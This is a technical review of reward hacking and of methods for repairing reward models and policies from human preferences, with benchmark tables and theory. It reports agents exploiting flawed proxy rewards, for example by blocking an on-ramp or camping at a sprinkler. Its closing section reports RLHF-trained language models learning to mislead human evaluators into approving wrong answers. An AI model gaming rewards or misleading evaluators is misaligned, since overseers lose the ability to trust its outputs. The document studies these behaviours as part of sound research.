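Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that overrating is the more common problem. Known cases of reward hacking often involve a small reward that adds up in a way the designer didn't expect. For instance, an agent in a racing game may loop through checkpoints to collect points and never finish the race.

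In these examples, changing one score does not change the others, but a real correction that lowers the reward for a transition in A also lowers the score of every other trajectory with that transition. The penalties cover only the trajectories that people compared, so a neural network fitted to those trajectories may also change the rewards for other transitions.

### Tests on four tasks with known exploits

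The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks in which the proxy reward was known to produce reward hacking.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy reward | What the policy learns from it | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict restrictions when few people are infected | Imitates real government decisions | 6,241 |
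| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Measures average speed instead of journey time | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few drives by a model of human drivers | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Treats tomatoes as watered when the agent is at a sprinkler | Goes to the sprinkler and stays there | Waters three of the nine tomatoes | 361 |

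A simulated labeller made all the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model and each trajectory's total true reward. Making so many comparisons would be a burden for people. One round of the pandemic task used 6,241, almost nine times the 700 that Christiano and colleagues collected for each simulated robot task. But those pairs contain only 158 different trajectories, so people might be able to rank the trajectories instead of judging every pair.

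The alternatives in the test included learning a reward from scratch (with an ensemble choosing the pairs) and training on the uncorrected proxy reward with the divergence penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues. Residual reward modelling was also tested. It too learns a correction, but it uses only the ordinary preference loss and compares the trained policy's trajectories with one another. The researchers also added divergence penalties to the residual method and to learning from scratch.

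After two rounds of repair, Preference-Based Reward Repair was well ahead of every alternative on every task except traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks, and its policies earned more true reward than the reference policies. These results were averages over three random seeds.

The researchers later ran the methods that learn from preferences with six more seeds, in most cases for fewer rounds. They dropped the two best and two worst of the nine results and averaged the rest. On every task except traffic, the repair method was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round. No alternative was significantly better than it after the first round of comparisons.

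Learning from scratch was often unstable. On the tomato task, after about 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward gave points whenever the agent was on a square with a tomato. This fitted the data, because the labeller had consistently preferred trajectories that visited more of these squares. But the true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, and the policy trained on the learned reward stayed at a single tomato.

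The researchers chose learning rates and network sizes using preferences that included trajectories from a policy trained on the true reward. They did this both for learning from scratch and for learning a correction, so it didn't obviously favour their own method. But it makes the comparison between the methods unrealistic in one respect, because a developer with a real task would have no such policy.

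Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested the repaired rewards by training new policies on them, with new random seeds and for longer than during the repair. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, longer training gave the same or better results. In insulin dosing, the new policy did well at first but got worse with much longer training. The repair had apparently fixed the flaws that a policy could find in the original training time, but not those that took longer to find. They recommend training a new policy for only as many steps as each policy received during the repair.

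### What the loss and the reference policy contribute

Replacing the three-part loss with the ordinary preference loss made results less stable and lowered the true reward on all four tasks. The tomato task shows why most clearly. In early rounds, the labeller usually preferred the reference policy's trajectories, so the ordinary loss raised the reward for the transitions in them. The next policy then visited the same three tomatoes and had little incentive to look for the other six.

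Removing either penalty alone worsened the policies in the pandemic and insulin tasks. The pandemic policy worsened more without the penalty on agreed pairs, and the insulin policy worsened more without the penalty on raising preferred trajectories. On the other two tasks, either penalty was enough on its own.

Adding the three-part loss to the residual method was not enough to match the full repair method, which still needed fewer comparisons on every task except traffic. Taking half the pairs from the trained policy alone, without the reference policy, slowed early progress on the pandemic and tomato tasks and led to a later decline on the insulin-dosing task. However, the pandemic policy eventually did better than with the original method.

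Surprisingly, a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a good one, presumably because its trajectories still differed from the exploit. The quality of the proxy reward mattered more. With a randomly initialised neural network as the proxy reward on the tomato task, the method no longer came close to the best possible performance. It succeeded with proxy rewards that underrated some good behaviour, although it needed more comparisons on the tomato task.

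The researchers varied label noise only in the tomato task, where more noise clearly reduced performance. They halved the labeller's sensitivity to differences in reward, so its accuracy on a pair it had judged correctly 90% of the time fell to 75%.

### What the theorems assume

The paper proves two main kinds of guarantee about the method, under different assumptions. The first is an upper bound on cumulative regret, the total true reward lost over T rounds because the compared policies are not the best available. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this bound grows in proportion to √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the bound on total loss and halves the bound on average loss per round.

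This regret bound assumes that a trajectory's true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the features and weights have known limits, and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. A separate theorem for environments with unknown dynamics also requires finite numbers of states and actions.

The regret bound covers a version of the method with an extra exploration step. In each round, this step finds the policies that could still be the best, given the comparisons so far. It compares the trained policy with the reference policy only if both are in this set and comparing them would be nearly as informative as comparing the most uncertain pair in the set. Otherwise, it compares the most uncertain pair. This calculation is impractical when the reward is a neural network, so the researchers left it out of the version they tested on the four tasks, and the bound does not cover that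 version.

The full version ran in three tiny random environments with six states and three actions each. Cumulative regret grew more slowly than √T in the second half of training. But the method ruled out policies only when its confidence range was much narrower than the one in the proof, so these runs tested how the method behaves and not the bound's constants.

The second guarantee applies to the method without the extra step. If training produces the same policy in two successive rounds, that policy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The argument is short:

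- In the earlier round, people compared this policy's trajectories with the reference policy's.
- The corrected reward fits all the resulting labels.
- The policy is optimal for the corrected reward, so none of its trajectories can rank below one of the reference policy's.
- People must therefore have judged its trajectories at least as good.

This argument requires error-free labels and comparisons that cover every trajectory either policy could produce. Training also has to find an optimal policy for the corrected reward, and the two penalties have to vanish. The proof also assumes that people judge a trajectory by how much reward each action gave up compared with the best possible action, and that the correction is fitted to such judgements. In the experiments, the labels were noisy and depended on total reward, and the labeller saw between 19 and 79 trajectories from each policy.

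The proof does not guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing. Doing no worse than the reference policy is also a low standard when that policy is random, though the experiments suggest the method can do much better.

### Residual reward models for robots

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, report much better results for the residual method than it achieved on the four reward-hacking tasks. Their reward for taking action a in state s is

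r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a)).

The starting reward, r₀, stays fixed, and r′ is a correction between −1 and 1 learned with the ordinary preference loss. Because r′ also takes the value of r₀ as input, it can learn where r₀ is reliable and where it should be reversed.

The researchers tried three kinds of starting reward: a hand-written measure (such as the distance from the robot's hand to an object), a formula written by the language model GPT-5, and a neural network trained on demonstrations. In the simulated manipulation tasks, all three led to significantly better results than PEBBLE, the algorithm the method builds on, which learns a reward from scratch.

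Much of the method's success came from the correction. In an ablation on simulated robot-arm tasks, policies trained on the starting rewards alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding the correction raised success to 100%. When the sign of the starting reward was reversed, the method still reached 100% on one task, but on another it learned more slowly than when starting from scratch.

A starting reward also reduced the damage from wrong labels. The table shows success at pressing a button when the simulated labeller reversed some of its choices. The comparison is with another algorithm that learns a reward from scratch.

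| Starting reward | 10% of labels wrong | 15% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Written by GPT-5 | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The researchers trained policies in simulation and tested them on a real robot arm without further training. One task was to pick up a cube and take it to a target. The starting reward measured only the distance between hand and cube, so the information about the target had to come from the preferences. The policy succeeded in 85% of real attempts after 600,000 training steps and 95% after 800,000, compared with 0% for PEBBLE at both points. For pushing a cube, the policy led PEBBLE by 70% to 50% at first and by 95% to 90% later, so the main benefit there was faster learning.

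These comparisons again came from a simulated labeller. In a separate test, five volunteers provided 400 preferences for a simulated window-opening task, and the residual method again learned faster than PEBBLE. But the volunteers could see each clip's total true reward above the animation. The researchers intended this total as a guide for close pairs, and they show comparisons in which most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total. Even so, seeing the totals may have made the labels more consistent than unaided judgements would have been.

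The residual method probably did well on these robots because a policy trained on the starting reward already made some progress. Moving the hand towards a cube is a useful first step in picking it up. On the tomato task, the starting reward sent the policy straight to the sprinkler. All the compared trajectories came from that policy, and the best of them watered a few tomatoes along the way. The correction raised the reward for those squares, so the next policy returned to the same part of the grid and never explored the rest.

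The limit on the correction may also have mattered. Cao and colleagues explain that a correction between −1 and 1 can't fix a starting reward with a much larger range, so they rescale the starting reward where necessary. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report using the same limit in their version of the residual method but don't mention rescaling.

A starting reward can also slow learning without leading the policy to the wrong behavior. For a simulated two-legged walker, GPT-5 wrote a reward formula that added points for speed, upright posture and height. The walker could collect about half the maximum reward by standing still in the right posture. The correction first had to cancel this incentive to stand still, and learning was slower than with a hand-written reward for staying upright.

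### Starting from a learned reward model

Developers could apply the same approach to a reward model trained on preferences by freezing it and training a second network whose output they add to its scores. The clearest support comes from an experiment in which Cao and colleagues started with a reward network learned from demonstrations. Success at pressing a button stalled at 20% when they trained that network further on preferences, but reached 100% when they froze it and learned a correction.

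They attribute the failure to the change of training objective. The network first learned to match demonstrations, and when it switched to predicting preferences, its training signal fell almost to zero. This result may not apply to a reward model that was trained on preferences from the start, because new comparisons would not change its objective.

The penalty on agreed pairs is harder to justify for a learned reward model than for a hand-written reward, which may be sound except for one missing or badly chosen term. A learned model can rank many pairs correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose it adds a point for every 100 words, and a person prefers a 400-word answer to a 200-word one because the longer answer is more informative. The pair counts as agreed, so the penalty discourages any change to either score. If most pairs are like this one, the penalty helps preserve the length bias until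 enough contradictions accumulate to outweigh the penalty.

The reference policy may also need more thought. For a language model, the obvious choice is the policy from before reinforcement learning. It would provide a useful contrast if that training had made answers longer or more flattering, but it would be less useful for a fault that predates the training, since both policies' answers would share it.

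*One Bias After Another* tests a more targeted repair on language reward models. It found that five high-quality models still had biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence, as well as newly identified biases related to the order of answers and the styles of particular language models. The proposed correction, mechanistic reward shaping, is applied after a reward model has been trained. Using few labels, it reduced the targeted biases without making the scores less accurate overall. The method is meant for simple biases, in which the reward model has learned to favour a feature that merely accompanies quality, so developers need to know which feature to target before using it.

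## Can a human correction change the policy directly?

People can correct a policy's behaviour without first retraining a reward model, sometimes within minutes. The repairs described so far changed a reward and then retrained the policy on it. More direct methods adjust the weights used to choose a trajectory, train the policy directly on human comparisons, or learn from moments when a person takes over the controls. These methods are simpler and often faster, but they can still overoptimise, and most don't give the developer a separate score to use elsewhere.

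### Returning a slightly better trajectory

In coactive learning, the system proposes the trajectory it scores highest, and the person returns one that is somewhat better. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, developed the idea for systems such as search engines. The score is a weighted sum of features, w · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing trajectory y in situation x. After each correction, the weights move by the difference in features:

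new w = w + φ(x, correction) − φ(x, proposal).

The system always picks the highest-scoring trajectory it can find, so new weights can change its next choice, with no separate policy to train.

Suppose a robot carries a knife past a person, and the two features are the directness of the path and the distance from the person. The robot starts with weights (1, 0), so only directness counts. The corrected path's features differ from the proposed path's by (−0.2, 0.6), and adding this difference to the weights gives (0.8, 0.6).

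| Trajectory | Features | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's proposal | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Person's correction | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.70 | 1.04 |

The correction now ranks above the proposal. One update isn't always enough, because it raises the correction's score relative to the proposal's by only the squared length of the feature difference, which here is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. With starting weights of (3, 0), the correction would have started 0.60 behind and still been 0.20 behind after the update, so the person would have to correct the robot again.

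Every such correction creates a contradicted pair because the proposal had the highest score. The person can also return a trajectory that the system would never have proposed, which they can't do when they only choose between two of the system's own attempts.

How fast the system improves depends on how good the corrections are. Shivaswamy and Joachims call a correction α-informative if it closes at least a fraction α of the gap in true quality between the proposal and the best possible trajectory. They let the correction in round t fall short of this by an amount ξ_t. The average regret over T rounds is then at most

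(1/(αT)) × (sum of all ξ_t) + 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T),

where w\* is the list of weights that describes the person's true preferences, ‖w\*‖ is its length, and R is the greatest possible length of the feature list.

If R and ‖w\*‖ are both 1 and every correction closes half the gap, the bound after T rounds is 4/√T, which is 0.4 for 100 rounds and 0.04 for 10,000. If corrections close only a tenth of the gap, reaching the same bound takes 25 times as many rounds. Shortfalls are more serious because more rounds don't reduce their effect. With α at 0.5, an average shortfall of 0.05 always adds 0.1 to the bound.

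In the proof, each correction moves the weights towards w\* in proportion to how much it improved on the proposal. But the proposal outscored the correction under the old weights, so each update points partly against those weights, and their length after T corrections is at most 2R√T. The total improvement from all T corrections is therefore at most 2R‖w\*‖√T, so the average improvement has to shrink as T grows. If corrections always close a fixed fraction of the gap, the average gap has to shrink too.

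Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general. Updating only once every k rounds multiplies the second term of the bound by √k, so waiting 100 rounds between updates makes that term ten times as large. These results assume that a weighted sum of known features can describe what the person wants.

One study tested whether ordinary behaviour provides good enough corrections, using records of 16 students answering questions with Google. Moving the results a student clicked to the top of the list gave a "corrected" ranking. According to five human assessors, it was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Most of the remaining rankings hadn't changed. Clicks were still informative when some students received Google's top ten results in reverse order.

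Robots need more deliberate corrections. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, taught robot arms to handle groceries at a checkout, and Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, added household chores. People could choose a better trajectory from a ranked list on a tablet, push the arm into a better position at one point on its path, or drag that point on a screen. Pushing the arm is useful when all the trajectories on the list are bad but in the right order, because the robot would learn nothing new from a choice among them.

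The robots' features included whether objects were heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic. What a robot learned about carrying water near a laptop could therefore apply to another electronic device. To test this, the researchers had experts rate 3,400 trajectories from 1 to 5 and measured how well the learned scores reproduced the experts' rankings. Robots that had trained on similar tasks ranked trajectories for new tasks better at first, but robots that started from scratch eventually caught up.

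Jain and colleagues also tested a method that treated each correction as the best possible trajectory. It did much worse, because the corrections were only improvements and often contradicted one another when treated as optimal. Their own method needed only a few corrections, which took users a few minutes. But researchers had to design the features by hand, and the features that make a chatbot's answer good are much harder to list.

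### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no such list, because it trains the probabilities of a language model. It replaces each score in the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's implicit reward, described earlier. The prompt-only term that separates the two cancels between responses to the same prompt, so the loss becomes

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ),

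where y⁺ is the response the person preferred and y⁻ is the one they rejected. The expression in the outer brackets is the margin between the policy's implicit rewards for the two responses. Training widens this margin directly, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning.

A pair matters more when the loss changes faster with its margin. As with a reward model, the size of this slope is one minus the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the person's choice. The table uses a β of 0.1 and lists how much more the policy has raised the log probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one.

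| Change in log probability, preferred minus rejected | Margin | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +20 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

A pair that the policy ranks wrongly by this margin has about seven times as much weight in the training update as one it ranks correctly by the same margin. But the ranking is relative to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy was 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one, and training has reduced this to 100 times. The margin is now positive, so the pair counts as correctly ranked, even though the policy is still 100 times as likely to write the rejected response.

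The loss also depends only on the margin between the two responses. If the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the margin grows even though both are less likely. This happens in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* explains that developers usually train the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so moving away from it tends to make those responses less likely. The lost probability goes to other responses, including some nobody has compared.

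The same 2024 experiments tested whether skipping the reward model prevents overoptimisation. The researchers trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven strengths of the KL penalty. They used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved away from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell, as they do with a separate reward model. With weak penalties, the policies often performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. This decline began before training had used every comparison once, so repeated exposure to the same pairs can't have caused it.

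The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. IPO, a related method, resisted overoptimisation better than DPO. It replaces DPO's loss with (margin − 1)², which rewards the policy for widening the margin up to 1 and penalises it for going further, so at a margin of 2 IPO narrows the margin while DPO keeps widening it.

### Old comparisons or fresh ones

The 2024 experiments were offline, meaning all the comparisons existed before training began. Online DPO collects new comparisons as the policy changes. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, the current policy writes one response and a recent copy of it writes the other. A labeller chooses between them, and the policy trains on all the comparisons collected so far. Each correction can address the policy's current behaviour, without anyone having to retrain a reward model between corrections.

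Online collection has its own weakness, because people compare only the answers the policy produces. If a few early comparisons go against a promising style of answer, the policy soon writes it less often. If the style's share of answers falls from 10% to 0.1%, the share of pairs that include it falls from about 19% to about 0.2%, so a mistaken judgement can go uncorrected for many rounds. Zhang and colleagues designed their bonus for unfamiliar responses partly to prevent this. They also cite theoretical work showing that relying on chance variation in the policy's answers is inefficient when good answers are rare.

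Fresh comparisons also may not make up for not having a reward model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the variants without a reward model were not competitive with the online method that used one.

### Learning from a driver who takes over

A person supervising a car or robot shows disagreement most clearly by taking the controls. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) turns these takeovers into preferences. Once a second, its driving simulator shows where the car will go over the next ten time steps if the policy keeps repeating its current action. If the path leads to a crash or off the road, the person takes over with a gamepad.

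A careful person takes over early, so the car never reaches the dangerous positions and the person never demonstrates what to do there. The method therefore assumes that the person's action would also be better than the policy's in each of the first few positions on the predicted path. With four predicted positions plus the current one, each step of human control yields five preferences, and a takeover of ten steps yields 50.

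The policy then trains on the sum of two losses:

loss = average of −log σ( β log π(a_h | s̃) − β log π(a_n | s̃) ) + average of −log π(a_h | s).

Here a_h is the human's action, a_n is the policy's, s̃ is a current or predicted position, and s is a position where the human actually drove. The first part is like DPO without a reference policy, and the second trains the policy to imitate the human.

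The assumption weakens further along the path. A slight turn that avoids a parked van now may not be enough when the car is closer to it. Cai and colleagues prove that, when β is small enough, the gap in performance between the human and the policy is at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist,

where ε is the remaining training error, δ_pref measures how far the assumed preferences differ from the person's real ones, and δ_dist measures how far the positions in the data differ from those the policy visits. Using more predicted positions reduces δ_dist but increases δ_pref. In the driving tests, four positions worked best.

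Five students with driving licences and video game experience took part. The table shows how often the trained policies reached their destination on new roads without help. In Thrifty-DAgger, the policy requests help, and Proxy Value Propagation also learns from human takeovers.

| Method | Steps under human control | Total training steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded human driving | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0% |
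| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 10,000 | 45% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 4,900 | 10,000 | 46% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 10,000 | 76% |

The human drivers themselves succeeded 95% of the time. Training with the new method took 12 minutes. The person had to watch the screen throughout, but the count of steps under human control does not include that effort.

The learning method probably accounts for at least part of the gain, although seeing the predicted path may also have helped people take over at better moments. In a second set of driving tests, a trained expert policy replaced the human and followed the same takeover rule with every method. Predictive Preference Learning reached 80% success with 1,200 expert steps, compared with 56% for Proxy Value Propagation with 2,500. The expert policy's own success rate was 83%.

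The reduction in expert steps was less consistent on simulated robot arms. For wiping a table, the method needed about 200 expert steps instead of 2,300 and succeeded more often (80% compared with 58%). For fitting a metal ring over a peg, it raised success from 35% to 51% but used almost as many expert steps as Proxy Value Propagation.

Both parts of the loss were necessary. With the simulated expert, the full method succeeded in 81% of drives, imitation alone in 42% and preferences alone in 4%. A preference between two actions doesn't rule out a third, worse action, so the imitation loss probably kept the policy close to sensible driving. Replacing the preference loss with DPO's made almost no difference, but DPO also needed a reference policy trained on 10,000 expert steps. Using IPO's loss instead, which resisted overoptimisation on Reddit summaries, reduced success to 35%.

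The method doesn't need a perfect forecast. With a simple physics formula that treated all other vehicles as stationary, it succeeded 78% of the time, almost as often as with the full simulator. But it was tested only in simulation, and it assumes that the person always knows the right action and carries it out accurately.

*FlowPRO*, the 2026 robot method, rewinds to just before a mistake and has a person demonstrate the right movement from there, so no one has to guess what the person would do in a predicted position. But the robot has to make the mistake first, which is acceptable when the mistake is dropping a box but not when it is hitting someone with a car.

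### Tracing a bad answer to its training data

Sometimes a developer knows that an answer is bad but has no better one to pair it with. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding the old comparisons that led the policy to write the bad answer. The method does change the reward model, but without retraining it from scratch.

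In one example, someone asks what to wear to a job interview at a coffee shop and says they want to look professional. The policy suggests soft leggings or jeans with a loose T-shirt. One of the comparisons behind this answer came from a conversation about comfortable, casual trousers, where the labeller had preferred an answer that recommended leggings. That advice was reasonable there but misleading for the interview.

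To find such comparisons, the method takes features from the reward model's last layer and represents each comparison by the preferred answer's features minus the rejected answer's. It then adds the comparisons closest to the bad answer, one at a time, until a weighted average of them matches the bad answer's features as well as the data allow. Suppose the bad answer's features are (0.6, 0.4), and two comparisons have feature differences of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Averaging them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduces the bad answer's features exactly. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher in the first comparison and 1 point higher in the second, the weighted average accounts for a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

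Deleting these comparisons could harm answers to other questions, such as the one about casual trousers. Liu and colleagues instead weaken the comparisons' influence by running the reward model's training on them in reverse for a limited time. They then train the policy on the new scores, but only for prompts that had received bad answers. For all other prompts, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to its previous behaviour.

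The tests used 500 prompts for each of four combinations of language model and task. Between 24% and 29% of the original answers were unsatisfactory, and the search traced them to roughly 800 to 1,100 comparisons, about 2% of the reward model's training data. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the repaired policy's answers to the original policy's.

| Version of the method | Prompts with unsatisfactory answers | All 500 prompts |
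|---|---|---|
| With the KL penalty | 73–81% | 69–75% |
| Without the KL penalty | 84–92% | 32–46% |

Without the penalty, the repair fixed the bad answers but made many good ones worse. Judging by the figures, the repaired policy for the smallest chatbot tested won only about a fifth of the comparisons on prompts the chatbot had previously answered well. With the penalty, it won about two thirds.

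These results don't show that people would prefer the repaired answers. Another reward model picked out the bad answers and also served as a second judge of the results. The only human input was classifying 50 answers to set that model's threshold. Liu and colleagues also didn't try unlearning the same number of randomly chosen comparisons, which would have shown how much of the gain came from finding the right ones. They suggest that a user's complaint could one day trigger the search during a conversation, but the search would need to be much faster.

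### The value of a separate score

DPO removes a stage of training, and when a person takes over or pushes a robot's arm, the policy gets information about the right behaviour as well as the wrong one. But a separate reward model can score trajectories that nobody has judged. In offline DPO, each label applies directly to only two responses, and any effect on others depends on how the language model generalises.

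A developer can also use a reward model to pick the best of several answers, filter data, or train another policy. The methods that correct hand-written rewards keep this advantage, since a new policy can train on the repaired reward. Coactive learning also keeps a score, but the quality of that score is limited by the list of features it uses.

DPO's implicit reward can rank answers, but it is a poor check on the policy because it is computed from the policy's own probabilities. In the 2024 experiments with DPO, the implicit reward's accuracy on human comparisons had little or no relation to the quality of the policy's summaries, so developers still had to judge the summaries themselves.

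A developer who chooses a direct method can still train a reward model later, using people's comparisons of whole responses, which remain in the data. Takeovers are harder to reuse this way because they record which action was better at one moment rather than which of two complete drives a person would prefer.

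## What if the person who contradicts the score is wrong?

A label that contradicts the reward model should change the scores more when the person is more likely to be right. People misread, hurry and change their minds, so some contradictions are mistakes. Others come from people who want something different from the majority. Training can also make labeling mistakes more common, because a policy trained to win approval may learn to get wrong answers approved.

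### How much should one contrary label count?

Suppose a reward model gives trajectory A a 90% chance of being better than trajectory B, and labellers pick the worse trajectory a quarter of the time. A labeller picks B. Bayes' rule gives the chance that A is better all the same:

P(A better | label for B) = (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.75.

The label has lowered confidence in A, but A is still more likely to be better if the 90% is accurate. A trained policy favours trajectories that the reward model overrates, so the true figure may be lower, say 60%. The table covers 1,000 such pairs in each case.

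| True chance that A is better | Mistaken labels for B | Correct labels for B | Chance that A is better after a label for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 225 | 75 | 75% |
| 60% | 150 | 300 | 33% |

A developer who believed the inflated 90% would dismiss the contrary labels as probable mistakes, although two thirds of them were right.

The rate of contradictions over many pairs helps estimate the true figure, but only if the labellers' error rate is known. Labellers who err 25% of the time would contradict 30% of the scores if the 90% figure were accurate, and 45% if the true figure were 60%. But labellers who err 44% of the time would also contradict about 45% of the scores if the 90% figure were accurate.

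More labels on the same pair help if the labellers' mistakes are independent. Each contrary label then divides the odds on A by three. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1 after one contrary label, 1 to 1 after two and 1 to 3 after three. If A's true chance was 60%, one contrary label makes B the more likely winner.

### How often do labellers agree?

Agreement between labellers gives a rough estimate of their error rate. If every pair had one better answer and each labeller independently chose the worse one with probability e, two labellers would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². An error rate of 25% would give 62.5% agreement. The 73% agreement found in the early work on summaries corresponds to an error rate of about 16%.

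This estimate doesn't separate mistakes from differences of taste unless the same person judges twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, asked ten people to repeat some comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, which corresponds to an error rate of 20%. Where the original preference had been slight, they chose the same side in only 17 of 29, or 58.6%. The sample is small, but it suggests that a good part of the disagreement between people is noise that would also appear if one person judged the same comparison twice.

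Other recent agreement rates vary with the task and the number of options. In *TaP* (2025), annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, gave three annotators a choice of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of samples, only two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. Random guessing would have produced full agreement on only 6%.

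Published agreement also depends on which data the researchers removed. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of rated chatbot answers, reports agreement as a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control, which included keeping only the three annotators who agreed most out of as many as five. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because annotators reached no consensus, and reports agreement of 0.701 on a similar scale. Agreement on filtered data is a poor guide to how often people would contradict a score in practice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports the highest kappa of the three, 0.890, on about 40,000 samples.

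### Mistakes, tastes and values

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets, including labels that the published versions had left out or merged. It counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this measure, annotators were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2.

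The researchers then sorted samples of divided pairs by cause. A pair could have several.

| Cause of the division | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
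| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, the question was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and a person could prefer either without being mistaken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and that it is wrong to treat them as noise. Most of these preferences are about style or how to interpret a request. Differences in values appear mainly in pairs about safety and refusals.

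However, the evidence for stable tastes is indirect, because the researchers inferred causes by reading the answers and did not ask the annotators again. An annotator's choice between two answers of different lengths can still be nearly random, and the repeated comparisons suggest it often is. Noise and taste probably both contribute, but a single label per pair can't separate them.

### One score for people who want different things

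A reward model that gives each answer one number scores that answer the same for every user. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of short answers. The policy then exaggerates the majority's preference, even though the labels recorded the split correctly. If the reference policy wrote both kinds equally often, the best policy under a KL penalty writes short answers 88% of the time with β at 0.2, and 98% of the time with β at 0.1.

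Developers often take a majority vote on each pair before training, which widens the gap further because it removes the losing votes from the data. Zhang and colleagues trained a model this way to predict helpfulness ratings. On pairs where annotators agreed, it rated the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. Where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was still 1.34 points, well above the 0.86 points for pairs that most annotators called a tie. Training Bradley–Terry models on every individual label did not help either, as the size of the score gap was slightly worse than guessing at telling divided pairs from agreed ones.

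Their alternative gives each answer a mean reward and a variance. Suppose two answers have equal means, so a single-score model would score them equally however much people disagree. If the difference in their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5 across people, their model predicts that 68% will call a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20% will call a tie and 45% will strongly prefer one of the answers.

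These models predicted individual preferences as accurately as the ordinary ones and were better at spotting divided pairs. Given one divided pair and one agreed pair, they would pick out the divided one about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer could use this to set doubtful pairs aside, or to train the policy to ask what the user wants. But you can't tell from a high variance who prefers which answer, and careless labels would raise it too.

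### Training that makes people easier to mislead

The Bayes example treated a labeller's error rate as fixed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether that rate changes when the policy does. They hired 35 experienced readers to check answers about long passages and 10 students with programming experience to check short programs. The readers could see the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Each group judged outputs from before and after RLHF for 250 questions, without knowing which were which.

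For question answering, the researchers trained policies on two reward models, one specific to the task and one based on general chatbot preferences. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two easiest tests. Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved of them more.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
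|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

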